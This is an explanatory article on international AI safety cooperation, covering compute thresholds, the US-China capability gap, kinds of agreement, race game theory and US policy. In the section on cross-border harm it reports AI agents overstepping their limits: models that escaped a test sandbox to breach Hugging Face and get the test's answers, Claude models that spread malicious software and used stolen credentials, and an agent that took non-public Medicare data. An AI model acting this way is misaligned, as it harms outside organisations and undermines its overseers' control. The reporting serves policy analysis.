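# International cooperation on AI safety and the role of the United States and other governments

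## Frontier AI and the ways states make agreements

International cooperation on AI safety is governments' attempt to agree on how to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. It ranges from talks between officials to proposals for a treaty with inspectors. The United States matters more to it than any other country, because American companies build most of the leading systems and most of the world's specialised AI computers are in the United States. China comes second. Governments disagree about whether common rules are desirable, and those that want them disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should check compliance.

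A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan an experiment; a program that only plays chess does not count. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, set a record of 174 points on that scale, five more than the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Models that were at the frontier in 2024 are now far behind it. Lawmakers find such a changing definition awkward to work with, and this is one reason they often base rules on the amount of computing that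 goes into a model, which is easier to measure.

### Compute and chips

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights, which are set through training. Computers run the model on text, images or practice tasks, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. Compute is the processing that specialised chips do to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps.

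A training run of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 would need almost 8,000 years to complete the run, while 100,000 of them would need about a month.

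That is why developers buy so many chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide updated in November 2026, gives the release price of an H100 as $34,000 and the number of chips a frontier project needs as tens to hundreds of thousands. At that price, a hundred thousand H100s cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Each draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so together they use about 100 megawatts.

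Money alone is not enough to secure AI chips, because the supply chain depends on very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory the chips need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, but the heads of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

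This scarcity is useful to anyone designing an international rule. A hundred thousand chips in one place are expensive, hot and hard to hide, and they come from a handful of known factories, none of which is true of a computer program. Several governments already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. However, these thresholds stay fixed while computation gets cheaper. Nvidia's H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the company's leading chip of 2016, so a threshold that only the richest companies could reach when it was set comes within reach of many more a few years later.

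### Where frontier models come from

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese substitutes remain scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of all the compute in China, though the range is very wide.

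Chinese models are not years behind American ones, despite the seven-to-one gap in compute. Understanding how researchers measure the distance requires distinguishing open-weight models from closed ones. An open-weight model is one whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets customers use the model only through an interface it controls. According to the Associated Press article *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026), American companies pursue the frontier, mostly with closed models, while China seeks wide adoption of cheaper, open ones.

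*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent figures. It measures the lag of each major open-weight model from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the strongest model that anyone in the world could download was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind the best American product. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

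Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, one of the fields that worry governments most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Some of the underlying scores rest on only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) cautioned in *The Epoch Brief*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet come out. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

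These figures compare kinds of model, so they only roughly measure the gap between countries. A Chinese company may have a closed model better than Kimi, in which case China's real lag is shorter than three months. But Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the lag longer. All the measurements are consistent with a lag of months rather than years.

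Private companies do nearly all of this work. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that as the largest AI computers changed from scientific instruments into industrial machines, companies' share of them grew and the share of governments and universities shrank. This makes AI an unusual subject for diplomacy. When Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear warheads, each government owned the weapons it promised to limit. A treaty on AI would bind the states that joined it, but it would apply to OpenAI or Z.ai only after their governments had turned it into a law, a licence condition or a contract. The companies also have much of the technical knowledge needed to write a sensible treaty.

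### What a safety regime is for

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that states use to govern a subject together. Civil aviation and the trade in endangered species each have one. A safety regime for frontier AI would aim to reduce three risks.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a capable model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computers or developing a biological weapon. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each.

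Accidents are harms that nobody intended, as when a hospital or an electricity grid relies on a system that turns out to be unreliable.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a kind of accident, but it is worth treating separately from other accidents because the usual remedy for a malfunctioning machine, switching it off, has failed.

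The size of these risks is disputed. Baker and colleagues, who take them seriously, say that people still debate whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, but that a consensus that it is might form. The risks also depend on how a developer releases a model. Open weights have advantages. The AI Security Institute (AISI) notes, for example, that users can run the model privately and adapt it to their own tasks. But users can also remove the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall copies once they have spread. A rule that takes effect after release is therefore much less effective for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

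### From declarations to inspections

Governments that want to act together on such risks can choose among instruments of very different weight, which the table lists from lightest to heaviest.

| Instrument | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | State a shared view, without promising particular conduct | In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm |
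| Political commitment | Promise each other particular conduct, without legal force | Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, promise to restrict exports of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction |
| Technical standard | Adopt a common specification, which experts usually draft | International standards fix the dimensions of freight containers, so that a crane in any port can lift them |
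| Binding treaty | Accept obligations under international law | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, but provides for no routine inspections |
| Treaty with inspections | Accept obligations and admit outsiders who check them | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit chemical plants |

A treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies it, meaning that it formally accepts the treaty. Before ratifying, the state must obtain any approval its own law requires, which in the United States is normally a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Less formal agreements skip ratification and so are much quicker. Governments can settle a declaration at one summit, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and several more years to enter into force. This difference matters a lot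 because AI models are improving from month to month.

Technical standards do not fit neatly into a ranking of agreements by legal weight. A standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a treaty makes it compulsory, and it may then constrain a company more tightly than a treaty written in general terms. The practical effect of other agreements can also differ from their legal weight, since a treaty may contain only vague duties and a political commitment may specify quantities to the kilogram.

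### Four tasks

A regime has four separate jobs, whatever instrument states use to create it, and discussions of AI treaties often fail to distinguish them. An example from Baker and colleagues helps to show the differences. Suppose states agree that developers must test every new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable danger before releasing the model widely.

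Setting the rule means deciding which models it covers, which tests count and what result is too dangerous. These decisions are hard to get right. Even if inspectors could prove that a model scored below the agreed limit, the limit itself might be wrong.

Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party is keeping its promises. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would want to know whether a developer's declarations are true, for example whether the model that passed the test is the one that customers now use. They would also look for anyone training or running large models without declaring them, perhaps in a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes small laboratories and ordinary users.

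Enforcement is the response to evidence of a breach, such as fining a company, cutting off a country's chip supplies, or imposing sanctions. The body that verifies compliance need not be the one that enforces it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. In AI, a single device might be able to do both jobs by monitoring a chip and disabling it. Baker and colleagues advise caution about such devices and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

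Sharing benefits means giving members something in return for joining, such as access to advanced models, chips, or AI's medical and economic gains. This may be the main reason to take part for the many countries that have no frontier developer. Sharing benefits is distinct from setting rules, though the two are easily confused because a promise to share is itself a rule that somebody may have to verify.

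Doubts about whether inspectors could ever find a hidden data centre are a serious objection to one kind of verification. States could still write common tests, warn each other of dangerous incidents or share medical models without settling that question.

### Four positions

Most views on what governments should do are close to one of four positions, which differ in how many of these tasks an international arrangement would handle and how far up the ladder it would be.

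Some argue that the United States should keep its lead in AI and govern the technology through its own laws and institutions, without a global regime. This position was at the centre of a dispute at the United Nations in September 2026. Others want each country to build its own safeguards while Washington and Beijing keep limited contact on a few shared dangers, for example through an incident channel, an agreed line for governments to warn each other of dangerous AI events. Supporters of an international body want it to set safety standards for frontier models and check whether countries and companies meet them. Supporters of a verified treaty would go further and have states limit the most dangerous development, including work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

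## Why one country's safety depends on what others do

The case for any international arrangement on AI starts from the claim that a country cannot protect itself through its own laws alone. Three arguments support this claim. First, AI systems can do harm in countries whose governments have no say over how those systems are developed. Second, a country that makes its developers work carefully may fall behind one that does not. Third, where a single developer's mistake could hurt everyone, even the most careful country is still at risk from the least careful developer. Recorded incidents are relevant to the first argument, while the other two rest mostly on mathematical models.

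### Harm across borders

The clearest incident took place in Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was internally running an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using software and the internet, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

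The damage was slight. The government said that the agent had reached no personal information, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The delay angered ministers more. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company told Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days later. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response.

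A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was technically much more serious. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. During a test of hacking ability, the models had left an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems to get the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face is based in New York, so this case shows harm leaving a company rather than a country.

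The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model reached a company's database. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

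Anthropic initially described these cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. But in September, when it also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, it judged the behaviour misaligned, or contrary to what the developer intended, because the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

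Other tests had similar results. The British AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Axios reported that Meta, in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, said one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Google disclosed incidents too, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) puts the number of companies affected at three.

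These were all accidents, but misuse crosses borders too, because the people responsible may live in a different country from the developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. A developer can shut down a malicious user's account in any country, but only if the model is closed.

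The incidents show only that a system developed under one country's laws can enter computers in another without anyone intending it, and that the victims may not find out unless the developer tells them. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, and better national defences would have prevented some of the harm. Marles himself said that the Medicare data had not been particularly well protected. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department recommended, among other things, replacing old technology and connecting fewer government systems to the internet.

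Australia can also legislate. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a safety regulator whose standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to report incidents rapidly and could face financial penalties. This would give Australia leverage over OpenAI, which wants Australian customers, but not over a developer with no business there, even though an agent run by such a developer could get into the same portal. Albanese had already stressed the need for global safeguards in September, according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. The officials at PM&C also wanted international cooperation on standards and oversight alongside domestic regulation.

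### How a race wears down precautions

If a government makes its own developers work more carefully, a competitor that skips testing may get ahead, because testing takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to work out how much safety rational competitors would give up. The model is about teams of AI developers, but a team can equally stand for a country.

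Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

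The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. It is easiest to follow when all the teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader has an advantage of Δ (delta) over the runner-up and chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut. With full enmity (e = 1) and an advantage of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With an advantage of 1, the leader can be completely safe.

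Averaging over all the advantages that chance might produce gives the overall risk. For µ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In each row, the risk rises with the number of teams. At higher values of µ, however, more teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lowering enmity to 0.5 also reduces the risk, from 42 to 23 per cent with two fully informed teams.

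Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, whereas a leader that can see a close rival behind it drops precautions to stay in front. (When µ and enmity are both low, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.) The finding that ignorance is safest is awkward for international agreements, which usually depend on openness, but it concerns only knowledge of how advanced the teams are. The model does not consider what would happen if teams could observe each other's precautions and make a deal about them. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust such a deal would need, and they suggest merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on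 common aims.

The model has one race, one winner and no passage of time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds time. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. It gains less from copying as it draws closer, because less remains to copy. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from copying. If the leader then stops completely, the follower needs twelve months to catch up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

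Gan finds that capping the monthly risk that the leader's developers may run lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The cap slows the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which is when the follower can catch up. This result depends heavily on its inputs, which describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real countries can do. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research produces knowledge half as fast as the leader's. If the follower were as good at safety as the leader, a change of leader would matter less to the world, though it could still matter to the country that was overtaken.

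### Exposure to the least careful developer

In the race model, the risk depends only on the winning team's precautions, so a losing team's precautions protect nobody. When teams know only their own capability, the strongest team wins and is also the most careful, because it can take more precautions and still win. The least careful developer therefore does not always determine the risk.

The stronger claim depends on a different scenario, in which the race has no finishing line and every developer above a certain level could cause a disaster. Suppose there are five such developers, four of which each run a 1 per cent risk over some period while the fifth runs a 20 per cent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23 per cent. Halving the risk at all four careful developers lowers that to 22 per cent, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to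 14 per cent. A country that is home to the four careful developers could therefore reduce the overall risk very little by tightening its own laws.

This picture fits some dangers better than others. It fits the misuse of open-weight models well, because a single developer can make a capability available everywhere by publishing a model, and such models are only months behind the frontier. It fits the Medicare breach poorly, because that harm stayed where it occurred. Nobody knows how well it fits loss of control. A careless developer would matter less if the systems of careful developers could contain a rogue system.

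### Two states, three different problems

An example helps show what kind of agreement, if any, these pressures call for. Two states each decide whether their developers should be careful or fast. If only one is fast, it takes the lead and gains 100 points, while the other gains nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading and so expects to gain 50. If there is a disaster, each state loses L points and neither gains any for leading. The risk of disaster is zero if both are careful, 20 per cent if one is fast and 25 per cent if both are.

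If both states are careful, each gets 50. If only one is fast, it expects 80 − 0.2L and its careful rival expects −0.2L. If both are fast, each expects 37.5 − 0.25L. The table gives one state's expected result for three values of L.

| Cost of disaster (L) | Other careful: be careful | Other careful: be fast | Other fast: be careful | Other fast: be fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | −20 | 12.5 |
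| 400 | 50 | 0 | −80 | −62.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | −120 | −200 | −212.5 |

At L = 100, a state scores higher by being fast whatever the other state does: 60 against 50 if the other is careful, and 12.5 against −20 if it is fast. Both therefore choose speed and get 12.5 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information does not solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 10 points by going fast. The remedy is to enforce an agreement to be careful. A penalty of more than 10 points removes the incentive to break the agreement when the other state keeps it, and a penalty of more than 32.5 points makes care the better choice even when the other state is fast. If inspectors catch only half the breaches, the penalties have to be twice as large.

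At L = 400 the incentives change. A state now does better by being careful if the other is careful (50 against 0), but better by being fast if the other is fast (−62.5 against −80). This is an assurance problem, in which neither state wants to cheat but each may go fast because it fears that the other will. Verification remedies this by reassuring each state that the other is being careful, and neither needs to be certain. At L = 400 a state should be careful if it believes there is more than about a 26 per cent chance that its rival is careful. At L = 200, where the temptation to go fast is greater, the threshold is about 73 per cent.

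Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from losing control of its AI systems, but that restraint makes sense for each only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that both governments are better off complying. Her approach combines reassurance with some enforcement.

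When L is 1,000, each government does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 50 rather than −120 if the other is careful, and −200 rather than −212.5 if the other goes fast. Both will therefore be careful without a treaty, provided both know how large L is. If one believes that L is 100, it will go fast, and the other can then only reduce the risk of disaster from 25 per cent to 20.

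The thresholds in this example, L = 150 and L = 750, depend on the assumption that one careless state creates most of the danger. If each fast state instead added 12.5 percentage points of risk, both thresholds would be L = 300 and the assurance problem would disappear. Taking care would be the better choice above that value, whatever other states did, and never below it. The case for reassurance is therefore strongest for dangers that the least careful developer can create alone.

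### Objections

Companies and governments already have selfish reasons to be safe. A developer whose model breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers, and no government wants a disaster at home. Some evidence suggests that these motives work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced strict controls that it said would slow its research, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records.

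But in both cases the restraint came after the harm, and Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Self-interest also accounts only for one's own losses. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a government may give little weight to damage abroad. If a disaster would do 1,000 points of damage but the people deciding would bear only 100, they will act as if L were 100. The officials at PM&C similarly said that the market rewards developers for speed, and they wanted regulation to create equally strong incentives for safety.

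Another objection is that a large lead can give a country time to be careful. The race model supports this, since a leader with known rivals can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the same idea in a September 2026 essay calling for slower development. ABC News reported that he wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China but added that slowing down globally would require China's cooperation. President Trump gives priority to the lead itself and has said that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

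But the American lead is not large. Raschka measured a lag of three months for the best Chinese open-weight model, half the lag in Gan's scenario. A lead also makes nobody safer unless the leader uses it to take precautions, and competition at home may prevent that. The closest rival to Anthropic's best model is OpenAI's, not a Chinese one. Such domestic competition is partly an argument for national rules. If American developers skip precautions mainly because they compete with each other, an American law binding all of them could remove much of the pressure without any treaty, at least until Chinese developers caught up.

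Governments and industry leaders also disagree about the size of L. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considers the fears overblown. Amodei asked companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the request. According to Roytburg, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures in September 2026, but neither the United States nor China joined them. No disaster of this kind has happened, so there is no direct evidence to settle the disagreement. Gan runs his model with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and again with 25 per cent, and offers both as illustrations.

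The argument still holds when L is small. Even at L = 0, the two states in the example do better if both are careful, with 50 points each against 37.5, because a disaster would cancel the prize. The argument is weaker when a disaster is unlikely. If mutual speed carried a risk of only 1 per cent, then at L = 100 mutual care would be worth just 1.5 points more to each state, compared with 37.5 points when the risk is 25 per cent. The example also assumes that care has no drawbacks beyond its effect on the race, whereas real precautions delay useful products and cost money. If a safety rule took 5 points from each state, it would be worth adopting at a 25 per cent risk but not at 1 per cent. Two governments could therefore read the same incident reports, disagree only about how likely a disaster is, and reasonably reach opposite decisions about whether to sign.

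## The case for national leadership instead of a global regime

The United States is the most important country whose government has decided against common rules. Trump administration officials argue that the country makes AI safer and more useful by staying ahead, applying its own laws and sharing technology with countries it trusts. They believe a global authority would slow down careful actors and give hostile ones more power. Their position has changed little since early 2025, although it leaves more room for limited cooperation than their slogans suggest.

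### From Paris to the Security Council

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and that governments would regret buying cheap technology from authoritarian states. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

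In July 2025 the White House turned these themes into policy in *America's AI Action Plan*. In it, the administration accused the United Nations and other international bodies of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. But it also assigned a federal centre to test frontier models for national-security risks, so it objected more to who does the testing than to testing itself.

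Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took this message to the UN Security Council that September. *Kratsios On AI*, a supportive commentary from the Lexington Institute, summarized it as saying that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead the field permanently. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

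Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the economic argument in June 2026. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026), he criticised the UN for encouraging every country to build its own computers, data and models. If forty governments each fund a national champion, he argued, they will get forty copies of last year's technology in markets too small to support them. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, the ability to contribute something new. His example was 5G. The United States had no maker of core network equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and focused on the software and cloud services that use the network.

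Helberg made the same case two days later at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, where he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told the summit that global AI governance was a "myth", whether it came from the UN or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes.

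Helberg's argument is about industrial policy and has little bearing on whether countries should agree how to test the few models they all use. It may well be wasteful for forty countries to train forty similar models, but common tests would reduce duplication.

President Trump was blunter in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he said his government would now call "super intelligence" (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards, and Kratsios replied for the United States. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure, and he offered allies a share of the benefits (both sets of remarks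 are in ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). His warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026) still leaves room for dialogue itself.

### China, restraint and cheating

Most of these speeches rest on the belief that AI is a race with one winner. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever masters the technology first wins, according to Kovac (2026) in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. If so, delay is dangerous, because the winner could use AI to build better weapons, spy more effectively and set the technical standards that everyone else has to adopt. Someone who thinks AI is very risky could still prefer that American companies master the technology first. Gan's model gives this view some support,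 because capping the leader's risk raised the overall chance of catastrophe when a less careful follower could catch up.

That result, however, applies to a leader that slows down alone. If both countries stopped training larger models and kept their word, the leader would keep most of its advantage. A joint freeze would therefore suit Washington better than Beijing. China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it in second place unless it greatly fears the technology or gets something in return. This objection is harder to answer than Trump's. The idea of a race also assumes a finishing line, but if Chinese developers stay only months behind, the advantage of arriving first is temporary.

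Supporters of national leadership also expect a rival to cheat. American developers are subject to courts and a free press, and their employees talk to journalists, so the US government would struggle to break a promise in secret, while the Chinese government would find it easier. An agreement signed by both could therefore restrain only the United States.

How much trust an agreement requires depends on the size of the danger. In the two-state example, suppose that the United States keeps an agreement that China may be secretly breaking, and that without an agreement both states would move fast. If each state would lose 100 points in a disaster, the agreement is worth keeping only when the chance that China is honest is above about 46 per cent. If each would lose 400 points, 13 per cent is enough, because an unrestrained race is then worse than relying on a doubtful promise. Officials who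 think the risk is small are therefore consistent in demanding a lot of trust before they agree.

How much a secret breach would harm the United States also depends on what the agreement covers. The United States could lose its lead if another country secretly broke a limit on training, but if that country secretly broke a promise to report incidents, the United States would miss only a warning that it would not have received without the agreement.

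### Who would write the rules

Even people who favour cooperation complain that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams, while AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. Any permanent member of the Security Council, including China and Russia, can also veto a binding decision. American officials argue that a body with universal membership gives authoritarian governments a say over technology they could use for surveillance and censorship.

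UN officials reply that they have not proposed what Washington is attacking. In *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News report on the 2025 meetings, a UN official named Gill said that regulation stays with sovereign states and that it was a misrepresentation to say the UN was moving into it. According to a United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres had told the Council that states had agreed on rules for dangerous technologies before, in nuclear arms control and aviation safety.

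Gill's answer to the fear of a power grab is stronger than Guterres's answer to the charge of slowness, since states took years to build those regimes. But slowness and hostile membership are reasons to keep authority away from the UN, not to reject an agreement among five or ten states or technical standards that engineers write. And if the United States stays out of UN talks, the Chinese influence that worries it will probably grow. China's vice foreign minister spoke straight after Kratsios in 2025 and supported a central role for the UN in AI governance.

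Vance also said in Paris that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford an annual audit that could put a start-up out of business, and early rules tend to be based on the products that established firms already sell. In 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the related charge that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever holding that view.

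Lawmakers can avoid much of this harm by covering only very large training runs. A hypothetical $10 million audit would add 0.3 per cent to the $3.4 billion release price of 100,000 H100 chips. A start-up with a small model would not need an audit. A small company that adapts someone else's large open-weight model is a harder case, because lawmakers would have to decide whether the company or the original developer is responsible for the result.

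### Existing law and the size of the danger

David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told ministers of the G20 group of large economies in September 2026 that "a thicket of laws" already applies to AI. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reports that he opposed creating a new regulator. Fraud laws still apply when a swindler uses a chatbot, and people injured by a defective product can sue its maker. Trump told the General Assembly that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Earlier that month he had claimed extensive criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

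The American government has power over AI developers. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. General powers let a government stop a model, but they give a developer no advance notice of what it must do to be safe enough.

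The blackout also makes Helberg's offer harder to accept. His essay, published the same month, urged other countries to rely on a shared foundation of trusted technology instead of rebuilding it at home. Eighteen days without service would give a hospital or ministry abroad a good reason to want its own model.

Much of the existing law also takes effect only after harm occurs. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in without being told to, as happened with the Australian Medicare portal. It also gives foreign governments no right to a prompt warning.

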